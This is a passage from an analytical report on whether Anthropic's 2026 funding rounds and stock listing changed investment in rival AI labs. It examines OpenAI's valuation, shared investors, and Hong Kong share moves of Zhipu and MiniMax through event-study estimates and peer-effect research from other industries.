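Then both prices fell. OpenAI settled for $1.25 trillion, a figure its finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed on television, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars pour une valorisation de 1 250 milliards* (2026). That valuation excludes the new money, so existing shareholders' stakes had gained about 47% since March. Reports disagree about the valuation OpenAI first wanted. Two investors told Reuters it was $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, while Bloomberg's sources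 said $1.4 trillion.

Prospective Anthropic shareholders cut their estimates of its value in the same weeks, from about $2 trillion to as little as $1.2 trillion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the cuts to worries about spending on data centres and about new obstacles to building them after the US midterm elections. Those worries applied to both labs, but Anthropic's expected value fell by more than a third at its lowest, while OpenAI cut its asking price by 11%. The two declines are hard to compare because Anthropic's figures were estimates discussed for a future listing, while OpenAI's new price was one that investors had already paid.

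Dates like these can rule out an effect more easily than they can prove one. OpenAI's September request came four months after Series H, which was enough time for it to be a response, but OpenAI also released a new model and doubled its revenue in those months.

### Investors' own explanations

The person who told Bloomberg about OpenAI's September plans said that investors were leading the demand because revenue was growing strongly. OpenAI seems to have made a similar pitch, citing sales growth, the new GPT-6 Astra model and price cuts that had increased usage, according to The News International's *OpenAI seek to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion valuation*. None of the reported arguments relied on Anthropic's valuation. OpenAI might still have mentioned it in meetings, but a company asking for a higher multiple than its rival has little reason to dwell on the comparison.

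Some investors compared the two companies, and the comparison hurt OpenAI. *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf* (Stephan, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 1 December that OpenAI was struggling to finish its round even at the reduced price, according to half a dozen people with knowledge of it. An investor in both companies called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing and thought their valuations should not be within 20% of each other. With Anthropic worth about $1.4 trillion, that would make OpenAI worth at most $1.12 trillion. Two other investors thought OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion if the mood was bad.

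Their argument rested partly on the two companies' accounts. OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion from operations in its latest quarter, including shares paid to staff, while Anthropic lost $567 million (UDN's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*). OpenAI's loss for that quarter was larger than Anthropic's total operating losses to date. Investors could see from Anthropic's prospectus that a company with more revenue was losing far less, so they had less reason to treat huge losses as the normal cost of running a leading lab. UDN also reports that Anthropic added to the pressure on OpenAI by listing at a lower value than first expected.

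The investors' comments are the most direct testimony that Anthropic's fundraising changed what investors would pay for a rival, in this case by lowering it. But the investors spoke anonymously, and those still deciding whether to buy OpenAI shares would gain from talk that the shares were overpriced, although those who already owned many would lose. The same market worries had also hit Google, Meta and Nvidia. And OpenAI had reduced its price before Anthropic's shares started trading, though after Anthropic published its accounts.

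Wealthy individuals also seem to have changed their minds. They had invested about $3 billion in OpenAI through banks in March, but one adviser to such clients told the Financial Times that none of them wanted to join the new round, which he said had never happened before with an AI lab. He did not say they were buying Anthropic instead, so they may have lost interest in AI in general.

An investor who bought into a rival after failing to get Anthropic's shares would be good evidence that people who missed out on Anthropic fund its rivals. In the best-documented case of regret, however, the investor later put money into Anthropic itself. Iconiq, a firm that manages money for rich families, declined to invest early on, then led Anthropic's $13 billion Series F in 2025. Its founder, Divesh Makan, said in April 2026 that he wished Iconiq had invested even more, though by then the valuation had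 more than doubled, which made a small stake easy to regret. A fund that settled for OpenAI as a second choice would have good reason to keep quiet about it, so the lack of public admissions is weak evidence that no fund did.

### New labs founded by former staff

Several labs without a product raised large sums after 2024, which would be unexpected if large rounds deterred newcomers. SSI raised $2 billion in the second quarter of 2025, as did Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Reflection AI, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion later in the year, and humans&, another new lab with staff from established ones, raised $480 million in its first round, according to PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator*.

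Investors in these companies were paying mostly for people. All four rounds came after Anthropic's valuation had reached $61.5 billion in early 2025, and investors may well have thought that another group of former OpenAI employees might build a company worth that much. But OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025, then the largest private round in history, offered the same encouragement.

The $2 billion rounds that SSI and Thinking Machines each raised in spring 2025 also allow a small test of whether such rounds crowd out other young companies. PitchBook's *Q3 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* tracks the early-stage deals of top investors. Those deals totalled $6.1 billion in the third quarter, 3.2% more than in the second quarter excluding the two labs, which had taken about 40% of the second-quarter total. Funding for other companies hardly changed, so the two rounds neither took money from those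 companies' next deals nor brought a rush of money to them.

Older rivals also raised large sums after Series H. SSI received Nvidia's investment in July 2026. Mistral and the Chinese lab Moonshot raised $3.5 billion each in the third quarter, and by October another Chinese lab, DeepSeek, was close to raising $12 billion.

Mistral raised money around the time of two of Anthropic's record rounds. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic raised $13 billion and Mistral raised $2 billion, according to Crunchbase data in BusinessLIVE's *AI boom drives global venture funding to new heights* (2025). Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, and Mistral raised $3.5 billion later that year. Anthropic's second round was five times the size of its first, while Mistral's was 75% larger. If Anthropic's fundraising drew money to Mistral, the effect did not grow in proportion to Anthropic's rounds. Mistral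 may have needed less money, since it has never tried to match the largest labs' spending.

### Competing for the same investors

In October 2024, while raising $6.6 billion, OpenAI reportedly asked its investors not to back five rivals, including Anthropic, xAI and SSI. If investors comply, such a request crowds out investment in those rivals by agreement. Even a fund with plenty of cash and a high opinion of Anthropic cannot invest in it without upsetting OpenAI. The request also suggests OpenAI worried that its backers would finance several labs at once, or that they might share information with the others.

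By 2026 many investors owned both.

| Investor | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital | Joined Series G and co-led Series H | A major backer that also joined the round of November 2026 |
| Coatue | Co-led Series G | Part of the first $11 billion in November 2026 |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Joined Series G | Part of the first $11 billion in November 2026 |
| Amazon | Put $5 billion into Series H, after several earlier deals | Committed $50 billion in February 2026 |
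| Nvidia | Bought shares in the private placement at the listing | Committed $30 billion in February 2026 |

Axios expected most institutions to own every big AI company, as an index fund would, and concluded that the market was unlikely to be winner-take-all. But who owns the labs doesn't determine how many will survive. An investor who expects only one or two to succeed still has a reason to keep a stake in each, because it then doesn't have to guess which ones will.

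Shared ownership also limits how much of OpenAI's money could have come from investors who had missed out on Anthropic. Amazon, which already owned a large part of Anthropic, supplied 41% of OpenAI's March round. Coatue and MGX had both invested in Anthropic's Series G nine months before they invested in OpenAI in November.

Labs that seek money from the same funds in the same weeks can still hinder each other's fundraising. According to The News International, some investors saw OpenAI's hurry to close its round as an attempt to secure money that might otherwise go into Anthropic's listing. OpenAI had only $11 billion by 6 November, 37% of its original target, and Anthropic raised about ten times as much two weeks later.

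OpenAI's shortfall would be stronger evidence of crowding out if other AI companies had also run short after Anthropic's large rounds. CB Insights' figures allow a rough check, because Anthropic raised all of its $95 billion in the first half of the year and OpenAI raised all but $10 billion of its total then. Excluding those two, AI companies raised an average of about $88 billion a quarter in the first half and $93 billion in the third quarter, the first full quarter after Anthropic's $65 billion Series H. Data companies' figures differ too much for that to count as an increase. The round neither sharply reduced nor sharply increased funding for the rest of the industry in the following months, although a gain and a loss of similar size could have cancelled out.

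Over a longer period, funding for the rest of the industry clearly grew. AI companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic raised $268 billion in the nine months, about 50% more than all AI companies, including those two, raised in the same part of 2025. Funding from smaller rounds also grew. *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that American companies across all industries raised $187 billion in rounds from seed to Series E, nearly double the 2025 figure. That total excludes Anthropic's Series G and H.

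Part of the explanation is that ordinary venture funds, which have a fixed sum to spend, supply only a small part of the money. American venture funds raised $67 billion from backers in 2025, about half the size of OpenAI's March round. Hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds, corporations and other non-venture investors took part in deals that made up 83% of the value invested that year (NVCA 2026). A sovereign wealth fund that wants shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI can sell bonds to pay for them.

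Small start-ups have more reason to complain. The number of AI deals fell by 21% in the first nine months of 2026, even as the total invested nearly tripled. Business Today's *AI startups now make up nearly half of US venture capital market* quotes PitchBook's analysts as writing that competition for the top companies "leaves the rest of the market fighting for capital". A fund that has invested in Anthropic may have no money left for a small software company, or it may have decided that small software companies will lose to Claude. In the second case, the start-up loses funding because of what investors believe about the leading labs, and it would not have received the money even if Anthropic had raised less.

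## How listed AI developers' shares moved on Anthropic's financing news

Private labs take weeks or months to agree on a price with investors, but the share prices of Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, change throughout each trading day. If news of Anthropic's fundraising changes what investors think a rival is worth, these two shares should move within hours. Hong Kong's market closes before New York's opens, so most American announcements arrive overnight, and investors in Hong Kong can first trade on them in the next session.

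The two companies serve as proxies for OpenAI but are smaller. Huxiu calculated that Zhipu was worth about $30 billion and MiniMax about $8 billion on 26 October.

### Calculating an abnormal return

In an event study, analysts calculate the abnormal return for the day of the news like this:

abnormal return = R − (α + β·Rₘ)

R is the share's return and Rₘ is the return of a market index. Beta (β) is how far the share usually moves when the index moves by 1%, and alpha (α) is the share's average daily return when the index doesn't move. Analysts normally estimate both from several months of trading before the event.

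Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, so 27 October was the first Hong Kong session after it. Huxiu reported that Zhipu's shares were up 7.81% that afternoon. They closed 8.9% higher at HK$550.50, while MiniMax's closed 1.09% lower at HK$172.20, according to am730's *恒生指數跌170點 滙控跌逾5% 智譜升近9%(更新)*. 东方财富网's *港股早盘冲高后回落，智谱逆势涨超8%与脑动极光狂飙引关注* (2026) reported that the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies in Hong Kong, fell 1.48%. Suppose both shares have an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.5. Their expected return is then 1.5 × −1.48 = −2.2%, so Zhipu's abnormal return is 8.9 + 2.2 = 11.1% and MiniMax's is −1.1 + 2.2 = 1.1%, slightly better than expected. With a beta of 0.5, MiniMax's abnormal return would be −0.35%.

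Alpha matters more for Zhipu because its share price has changed so much. The shares gained an average of about 2.7% per trading day from the January offer price to 24 June, then lost about 1.7% a day until 26 October. Using the first figure as alpha gives an abnormal return of 8.4% on 27 October, and using the second gives 12.8%.

The index is also an imperfect benchmark. Both companies had joined it by late May, according to a headline listed with *恒生科技指数跌近1%，AI大模型“双雄”小幅上涨｜港股收盘* (卢, 2026). If Zhipu made up 5% of the index, its rise on 27 October lifted the index by almost half a percentage point, which makes the calculated abnormal return slightly too small.

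### Two days of good news about the listing

On 21 August Bloomberg reported that Anthropic might publish its prospectus by the end of the month and expected its listing to match or beat SpaceX's record. MiniMax closed 11.86% higher that day and Zhipu 10.36% higher. At a beta of 1.5, the index would have had to rise almost 7% to account for Zhipu's gain, so Zhipu's abnormal return was almost certainly positive.

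The Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报 pointed out that both companies had good news of their own. A national supercomputing platform had begun offering Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model, and MiniMax had released a tool for making videos. But product news usually helps one company much more than the other. When users of the social network X claimed early access to a new MiniMax model in early December, MiniMax's shares rose 19.14% and Zhipu's only 3.04% (Leung, 2026, *MiniMax surges 19% on new model buzz, Hong Kong stocks slip*). The similar gains in August suggest a shared cause, which could have been the report about Anthropic or a better mood about AI in general. Zhipu's shares jumped suddenly near the end of the session, so comparing the times of the jump and Bloomberg's report to the minute would help show which it was.

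The October reaction was less uniform. The prospectus appeared to lift both rivals in the morning. MiniMax was up 4.94% at that point, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic冲刺万亿级IPO引共振 智谱涨近9%领跑市场* (2026), but lost all of that gain by the close.

Zhipu's shares had other reasons to rise on 27 October. The Hong Kong exchange had just launched an index of 40 AI companies, which gave funds a new benchmark to follow, and analysts at the broker CSC Financial expected new Chinese models within weeks. The shares had also risen on the previous two trading days, so the rally began before Anthropic filed. Many investors had already seen the draft prospectus in September, so they had less to learn in October.

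The February and May funding rounds are even harder to use. Zhipu listed on 8 January, so when Anthropic announced Series G there were at most seven weeks of trading from which to estimate Zhipu's alpha and beta. Series H came on 28 May, two days after the headline about the two labs joining the Hang Seng Tech Index, which requires funds that track the index to buy their shares. Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June, two trading days after Series H.

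### Bad news for Anthropic and the June rally

If investors see the labs as similar investments, Zhipu's shares should rise on good news about Anthropic and fall on bad news. The shares should do the opposite if investors see the labs mainly as competitors for the same customers.

Zhipu's shares soared in June 2026 after Anthropic's Fable 5 model, released early that month, went out of service. Dina (2026), in *Zhipu share sale*, argues that investors were betting on a geopolitical opening that a foreign government had accidentally given Zhipu. The shares had sold for HK$116.20 each in January and reached HK$2,980 in the week of 24 June.

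That week's high was more than 25 times the offer price, and much of the climb must have come before Fable 5 existed. Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026) attributes the wider rally in Chinese AI shares to Beijing's measures to spread the use of AI and its plans to make listing easier for AI companies. Zhipu's newest model had also impressed people abroad. Anthropic's $965 billion round and confidential filing came in the weeks before the peak too, which gave any investor who saw the labs as one kind of bet more reason to buy.

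The effect of competition was clearer on 26 October, the last Hong Kong trading session before the prospectus. Moonshot had released a stronger version of its Kimi K3 model over the weekend and cut its prices by about a third. MiniMax's shares fell by as much as 14% and closed 7.2% lower, while Hong Kong's main index rose 0.5%, according to 經濟通, a Hong Kong financial news service. Zhipu recovered from an early loss to close 1.3% higher. So a rival's better product can sharply lower one of these companies' shares while barely affecting the other's.

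Investors can believe that AI developers both share prospects and compete, so their response to news depends on what it changes. When a model goes out of service, its users need another supplier and rivals gain customers. When Anthropic raises money at a surprisingly high price, investors may decide that AI developers in general will earn more, which helps Zhipu's shares, but also that Anthropic can now afford to take more of Zhipu's customers, which hurts them. The share price shows only the net result of these two effects, as a funding total does.

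Comparing the two Chinese labs could help separate those parts. MiniMax earned 60.8% of its revenue outside China in the first half of 2026, so it probably competes with Anthropic for customers more directly than Zhipu does. If fear of competition affects share prices, MiniMax's shares should do worse than Zhipu's when Anthropic raises money. They did on 27 October, but investors may still have been reacting to Moonshot's model. On 21 August, MiniMax's shares did slightly better than Zhipu's.

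Commentators attributed Zhipu's share price rises in August and October to good news about Anthropic, and the rise in June to bad news about the company. Anyone who accepts both explanations after the event can connect almost any rise to Anthropic. Reporters also have no reason to write about days when Anthropic made news and Zhipu's shares hardly moved, so any set of dates taken from press reports is biased toward days when the shares did move.

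### Anthropic's first days of trading

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and briefly passed $115 before closing at $97.17. The closing price was 17% above the $83 offer price but almost 13% below the opening price.

It is hard to say whether this was good or bad news. On the day of the listing, 經濟通's *《日入而息》中俄美元首會晤，網易上季經調整盈利跌3.6%* (2026) reported that prices in the grey market, where shares trade before they officially list, pointed to an opening 20–26% above the offer price, or $99.60 to $104.60. The shares opened above that range but closed below it, so an initially positive surprise had turned negative by the end of the day. Comparing similar quotes for OpenAI or SSI from just before and just after Anthropic's pricing would test the effect on private rivals much more directly.

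On the second day the shares fell another 8.5%, according to The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals*, written with Claude's help, gives a closing price of $88.30, which would make the fall 9.1%.

Technology shares had been falling since early October and kept falling on both days. The Standard's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with US$81 billion offering* mentions worries about high valuations, the cost of AI infrastructure and Jensen Huang's sudden resignation as Nvidia's chief executive. On Anthropic's first day of trading, the Nasdaq fell a further 2.25%. 經濟通's *開市Go* links the fall to fears about AI companies' valuations and to signs that the US central bank would raise interest rates again. Investors also learned that day of tighter US controls on chip exports and a short seller's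 bet against the chip maker AMD, whose shares fell as much as 11%.

The table shows how the two Chinese labs' shares moved over those days. The figures come from 金融界 for 16 November, 东方财富网 for the 17th and 第一财经's *港股收盘｜恒指跌0.91% 智谱涨超9%* (2026) for the 18th. The later figures come from aktiencheck.de's *China-Tech*, The Standard's *Hong Kong shares fall at open, Alibaba down 3pc* (2026) and 中新经纬, which reported sharp falls on the 20th but gave no percentages for the two labs. The last column shows the Hang Seng Tech Index, except on 19 November, when it shows the main Hang Seng Index.

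| Hong Kong session | Latest news about Anthropic | Zhipu | MiniMax | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | Still taking orders for shares | down over 13% | down over 18% | −0.3% |
| 17 November | Still taking orders for shares | down over 5% | down over 7% | −1.1% |
| 18 November | Hours before the pricing | up over 9% | up over 4% | −0.6% |
| 19 November, morning | Priced above the original range | −7.2% | −8.6% | −1.9% |
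| 20 November | Up 17% on its first day | sharply down | sharply down | −3.8% |
| 23 November, opening | Down 8.5% on its second day | −6.6% | −6.6% | −1.9% |

The Chinese labs' shares fell after Anthropic priced its own shares high, after those shares rose and after they dropped. Neither shared optimism nor competition for customers would predict all three falls. Assuming a beta of 1.5, Zhipu's abnormal return on the morning of 19 November was about −4.4% and MiniMax's was about −5.8%. From those returns alone, one might conclude that Anthropic's strong pricing hurt its rivals.

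But Tencent, one of the largest companies in the Hong Kong index, had reported disappointing profits the evening before, partly because of its AI spending, and its shares closed 6.5% lower. Other Asian markets were mixed. Seoul's main index rose 1.4% and Tokyo's Nikkei 0.7%, according to a Dow Jones report, *MÄRKTE ASIEN/Uneinheitlich trotz Rekord-Börsengang von Anthropic*, but Taiwan's fell 4.4%. If investors across the region had been responding mainly to Anthropic's price, these markets would probably have moved more alike.

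A broad technology index was clearly the wrong benchmark for 16 November, because it barely moved while shares in makers of circuit boards, memory chips and optical equipment fell along with those of the two labs. Comparing the labs with an index of AI companies would have removed some of that common fall from the estimate, and perhaps some of the effect of Anthropic's news too.

Some commentators blamed the listing for the sell-off, which is the crowding-out argument applied to listed companies. The Straits Times called it a catalyst for the fall in AI shares, and 經濟通 wrote on 20 November that Anthropic had drained money from a Hong Kong market already short of it. Funds may well have sold other AI shares to pay for Anthropic's, but the commentators gave no figures for money leaving Hong Kong, and Alibaba's shares rose 3.5% that day after it reported results. The local chip makers that fell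 most had also just learned that TSMC, which manufactures chips for much of the industry, was restricting orders from Chinese customers. The Nasdaq had begun falling more than a month before Anthropic raised any money from the public.

### Zhipu's share sale

Zhipu is the clearest case of a rival using a high share price to raise capital. On 9 July it offered 19.8 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, 13% below the previous day's close, to raise HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) for hardware and research. That was seven times what it had raised by listing in January. The shares rose by as much as 9% after the offer (Cao, 2026, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*).

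At January's offer price, the same 19.8 million shares would have raised only HK$2.3 billion. To raise HK$31.4 billion at that price, Zhipu would have had to sell about 270 million shares, more than half as many as it had in October. A higher share price can therefore make possible a sale that existing shareholders would not have accepted before.

Anthropic's fundraising can have contributed only through news that came before July. The gains of August and October came too late, and if the loss of Fable 5 lifted the shares, that was a change in the products on sale, not an effect of what Anthropic told investors. Series H and the confidential filing remain as possible causes. If they had left Zhipu's price 5% higher in July than it would otherwise have been, the sale would have sought about HK$1.5 billion more, or roughly $190 million, for the same number of shares. (The 5% is invented.)

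The supply of Zhipu's shares was also changing. Early investors in newly listed companies usually agree not to sell for some months, and Zhipu's six-month restriction ended on 8 July. Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, put the value of shares coming onto the market at $11.5 billion. When Bloomberg reported on 24 June that Zhipu was considering a share sale, the shares gave up some of that day's gain. A company's own fundraising plans can therefore lower its share price around the time of a rival's financing news, making the effect of that news harder to isolate.

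By late November the opportunity to raise capital by selling shares had mostly gone. On 27 November, 每日经济新闻's *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026) reported a Zhipu share price of HK$350.40. At that price, 19.8 million shares would have raised HK$6.9 billion, less than a quarter of what Zhipu sought in July. MiniMax's shares had fallen below their issue price.

The fall also affects labs that have yet to list. Moonshot hopes to raise as much as $5 billion in Hong Kong in early 2027, DeepSeek is considering a listing, and a smaller lab, StepFun, may raise about $500 million. The Straits Times reports that the sell-off has complicated the timing and pricing of these listings, though the labs' plans do not depend entirely on Anthropic's shares. Chinese regulators have also pressed banks to bring better companies to market, and reportedly told some of them informally to pause listings.

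Analysts disagree about how Anthropic's listing will affect other AI labs' share sales. Kelvin Wong of the trading company OANDA told Xinhua (*U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO*, 2026) that a lasting fall in Anthropic's share price could lead investors to revalue AI companies generally. Kieron Poon of Aberdeen Investments thought a publicly traded market leader could help other labs sell shares whatever happened to its share price, because investors would have a benchmark and understand the business better. If Poon is right, some of the benefit to rivals would come from Anthropic's published accounts and would not appear as a rise in their share prices on any particular day.

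### How much a few days can show

Zhipu's shares often move as much as the 8.9% they gained after the prospectus. They rose or fell by 9% or more on at least four of the 15 trading days from 9 to 27 November, including a 10% fall on 13 November, reported by 陈 (2026) in *恒生科技指数跌超3%，AI大模型“双雄”下挫*, and a rise of almost 20% on 27 November. That rise cannot have been a reaction to overnight trading in Anthropic's shares, because US stock markets had been closed the day before for Thanksgiving.

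Four such days in 15 is roughly what one would expect from a share whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 8%. Such a share would have an abnormal return of at least 11.1%, up or down, on about one day in six by chance. October was probably calmer than November. If the standard deviation was 5%, a return that large would occur by chance on about one day in 40. It would then be reasonable evidence that the day was unusual, but it would not identify the cause.

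Averaging over many announcements reduces the noise, but slowly. With a daily standard deviation of 8%, it would take about 27 independent announcements to distinguish a typical effect of 3% on Zhipu's shares from zero at the usual 5% level, and more than 60 to distinguish an effect of 2%. Anthropic has made only a handful of funding announcements since Zhipu listed.

The share prices do count against the strong claim that Anthropic's listing gave these rivals a large and lasting lift. Between the close on 27 October and the day before their rebound on 27 November, Zhipu lost about 47% of its value and MiniMax about 45%. The Hang Seng Tech Index fell only about 8% between 27 October and 23 November, when it closed at 3,508, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong stocks inch down at close, Lenovo up 7pc* (2026). Even with a beta of 2, the index's fall would account for only about a third of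 the two labs' losses. Their shares might have fallen further or less far without Anthropic's listing, but any boost from it was too small or too brief to prevent a loss of almost half their value.

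## Studies of funding and stock-market listings in other industries

Economists studying other industries have decades of data on thousands of companies, rather than a handful of announcements by one lab. They find that companies tend to raise money after a competitor does, but the clearest evidence suggests that this happens because of rivalry between the companies, not because investors' beliefs have changed.

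### Drug developers that list after a competitor

Aghamolla and Thakor (2021), in *IPO Peer Effects*, followed 2,570 private drug developers in the United States from 2001 to 2016, 237 of which listed during that time. They counted two companies as direct competitors if both had a drug project for the same condition, using a list of 669 conditions such as sickle cell anaemia. In an average quarter, 0.31% of the private companies listed. If a direct competitor had listed within the past year, the chance rose to 0.44%.

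That increase is what remains after Aghamolla and Thakor allowed for other influences one by one.

| What the calculation allows for | Increase in the quarterly chance of listing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.239 |
| The company's age and drug projects, and lasting differences between companies | 0.237 |
| The above, plus share indices and the number of recent drug-company listings | 0.196 |
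| The above, plus anything else that affected every company in the same quarter | 0.157 |
| The above, plus the characteristics of direct competitors | 0.125 |

Controlling for market conditions removes about a third of the increase, the share explained by general enthusiasm. AI funding has grown so fast that a simple before-and-after comparison of labs probably exaggerates the effect even more.

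The final estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to 0.25. If it is causal, about 42 of the 237 listings happened when they did because a competitor had listed, but the number could be from about one to 83. Some of those companies would presumably have listed later anyway. A larger sample of 432 listings up to 2020, based on less complete data, gives a higher estimate of 0.193.

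Manski's reflection problem is less severe here because drug developers don't all have the same competitors. Assembly Biosciences listed in 2010, Horizon Pharma in 2011 and Intercept Pharmaceuticals in 2012. Horizon competed with Assembly on a gland disorder and with Intercept on a digestive condition, but Assembly and Intercept had no condition in common. Aghamolla and Thakor used listings like Assembly's to predict listings like Horizon's, and found that the predicted listings made companies like Intercept more likely to follow. News about the digestive condition could hardly have caused Assembly's listing, so shared news is a less likely explanation. The effect disappeared, as it should, when Aghamolla and Thakor assigned competitors at random.

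Aghamolla and Thakor then asked why companies followed. If a listing gave competitors useful information about investors, those that followed should have priced their shares more accurately, finished the process faster or raised more money. They found no significant difference in any of these. A big first-day rise in a competitor's shares also did not make a company more likely to list. But they had only about 200 listings to compare, so they could not rule out small differences. Their figures are consistent with followers raising between 24% less and 7% more than other companies.

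The evidence for rivalry is better. The effect appeared among companies in crowded fields but not among those with few competitors. It was also weaker when the listing company was further ahead. If that company's drugs were 18 percentage points more likely to win approval than the follower's, the effect shrank by about two-thirds, although this result is only weakly significant. Competitors that already had an approved drug prompted no significant response when they listed, but there were only 45 of them. This pattern is roughly what Tullock's contest predicts.

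A drug developer that goes public because its competitor can now afford more trials is reacting to the competitor's cash, which would not count as a signalling effect. Anthropic's fundraising could similarly push OpenAI to raise more, even if nobody outside Anthropic learned its valuation. Someone worried about an AI race might care equally about this effect and the signalling effect.

### Responses to private rounds

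Aghamolla and Thakor also looked at venture rounds and acquisitions. The table shows, in percentage points, how much a competitor's deal in the past year changed a company's chance of each kind of deal in a given quarter. A large round is one above the median of $8 million.

| Competitor's deal | Company raises a large round | Company lists | Another company buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large venture round | +0.189 (weakly significant) | +0.204 | +0.093 |
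| Listing | +0.070 (not significant) | +0.125 | +0.080 (weakly significant) |
| Acquisition | +0.080 (not significant) | +0.199 | +0.101 |

In Aghamolla and Thakor's study, the closest match to Series G or Series H is a large private round followed by a competitor's large private round. Half of all rounds are large by definition, so a company's chance of raising one was about 1.9% a quarter. That chance rose by 0.189 percentage points, or about a tenth, after a competitor raised a large round. When they included small rounds, Aghamolla and Thakor found no significant effect.

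The second row is the closest match to Anthropic's listing. A competitor's listing did not significantly change the chance of a large private round, and the plausible range is from about 6% lower to 14% higher. Aghamolla and Thakor suggest that a venture round is too small to counter a competitor's listing. That reason wouldn't apply to OpenAI, whose private round in March was larger than Anthropic's listing.

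These figures measure whether a company raised money, not how much it raised. OpenAI was going to raise money in 2026 anyway, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's fundraising changed the amount.

### Venture investors and public share prices

A listing also shows venture investors a public price. In *Venture Capital Investment Cycles*, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2005) found that when public markets became more favourable to an industry, the venture firms with the most experience in that industry increased their investments the most, and their deals did not turn out significantly worse. The data cover 1975 to 1998, so they end before the dot-com boom peaked.

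The pattern looks more like informed investors responding to real opportunities than investors following the crowd. If they had simply followed the crowd, we might expect the least experienced to have reacted most and regretted it later. By the same reasoning, a high price for Anthropic could lead specialist AI investors to put more into its rivals, and they might be right to do so. But a favourable market for an industry is much the same as general enthusiasm for it, and the study doesn't isolate the influence of any one company. Plentiful capital may also especially help unusual companies, since investors who can easily raise more money lose less by backing an idea that fails.

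Overvalued share prices can attract new listings. Swedroe's *Gaming the IPO Window* describes research that scored private companies by how overvalued their listed peers seemed. After accounting for differences between industries and years, companies whose peers were in the most overvalued third were 0.14 percentage points more likely to list. The average chance of listing was 0.76%.

The American Accounting Association's *Torpedo Your Competition* summarises research on listed companies that published pessimistic statements and deliberately lowered their reported earnings while a rival was preparing to list. The rival then sold its shares at a lower multiple, raised less money and was more likely to withdraw the listing. This is fairly direct evidence that what one company tells investors can change how much capital another receives. Anthropic will be the established company if OpenAI lists,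 and an unflattering comparison could reduce how much OpenAI raises even if Anthropic says nothing misleading.

### Price falls that have nothing to do with the business

Share prices may influence companies' managers as well as their investors. *Learning from Peers' Stock Prices and Corporate Investment* (Foucault and Frésard, 2013) found that companies invested 5.9% more when their peers' valuations were one standard deviation higher. The link was stronger where managers seemed to know less, which suggests that they were learning from the prices. The link weakened after a company listed its own shares. OpenAI's managers may therefore pay more attention to Anthropic's share price now than they would if OpenAI were also listed.

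But peers' shares often rise because the whole industry has better prospects, and managers might have invested more without looking at any share price. To isolate the price's own effect, researchers need a price change unrelated to the business. Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues looked for such changes in their 2019 paper, *Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment*.

In their model, a manager who invests K gets a payoff of θK − K²/2, where θ is the productivity of the investment. She doesn't know θ, so her best choice is to set K equal to her estimate of it. Her peers' share price P tells her something about θ but also contains noise, u:

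P = θ + u

Suppose a manager's own information suggests that θ is 100, and she gives that and the share price equal weight. If the price also indicates 100, she invests 100. If noise alone lowers it to 90, her estimate falls to 95 and she invests 95. If she recognised the noise, she would still invest 100. So if investment responds to noise, and the noise affects managers in no other way, they must have mistaken it for information.

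Dessaint and colleagues looked for noise in the forced sales of mutual funds. When a fund's customers withdraw their money, its manager has to sell shares, including shares in companies whose prospects haven't changed. The method had five steps:

1. For each listed American company from 1996 to 2011, outside finance and utilities, they identified peers by comparing the words companies used to describe their products in annual filings.
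2. They selected mutual funds that had lost more than 5% of their assets to withdrawals. They left out funds specialising in one industry, because customers might leave those after bad news about the industry.
3. They calculated how much of each share these funds would have sold if they had reduced all their holdings in proportion. Actual sales would also reflect the managers' opinions about which companies were worth keeping.
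4. They divided this amount by the total trading in each share and took the average across a company's peers.
5. They separated the part of the peers' valuations that the hypothetical sales predicted from the rest, then measured how the company's investment responded to each part a year later. They held the company's own share price constant throughout.

The price falls looked like noise. Shares dropped by about 10% and recovered over roughly two years, whereas a fall caused by bad news should have lasted. Insiders also bought their own companies' shares during the falls.

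Managers still cut their company's investment when the noise in peers' prices fell. A fall of one standard deviation went with a drop in investment of 1.5 percentage points of fixed assets, or 4.3% of average investment. Investment rose again the following year, as if managers had discovered their mistake. Dessaint and colleagues estimated that US companies delayed about $29 billion of investment a year in this way.

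They then compared divisions of the same company. These divisions share a chief executive, a share price and access to finance, so a problem with any of those can't explain why one division gets less money than another. In the same company and year, divisions whose peers had suffered forced sales received less capital than the others.

This study's design comes closer than the others to isolating a signal, but the effect was on spending rather than funding. Dessaint and colleagues found that noise in peers' prices was not significantly related to the cost or availability of outside finance. The price falls seem to have misled managers without changing what investors would provide. A lab whose managers become more ambitious after seeing Anthropic's valuation might later ask investors for more money, but the study doesn't test whether that happens.

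The study also doesn't test price rises, which are what the claim about Anthropic concerns. When customers put money into mutual funds, the managers mostly buy shares they didn't already own, so the effect on existing holdings is weak. The shares they do add to have often been rising already. The model predicts that a misleading rise would increase investment just as a misleading fall reduces it, but the data cover only falls.

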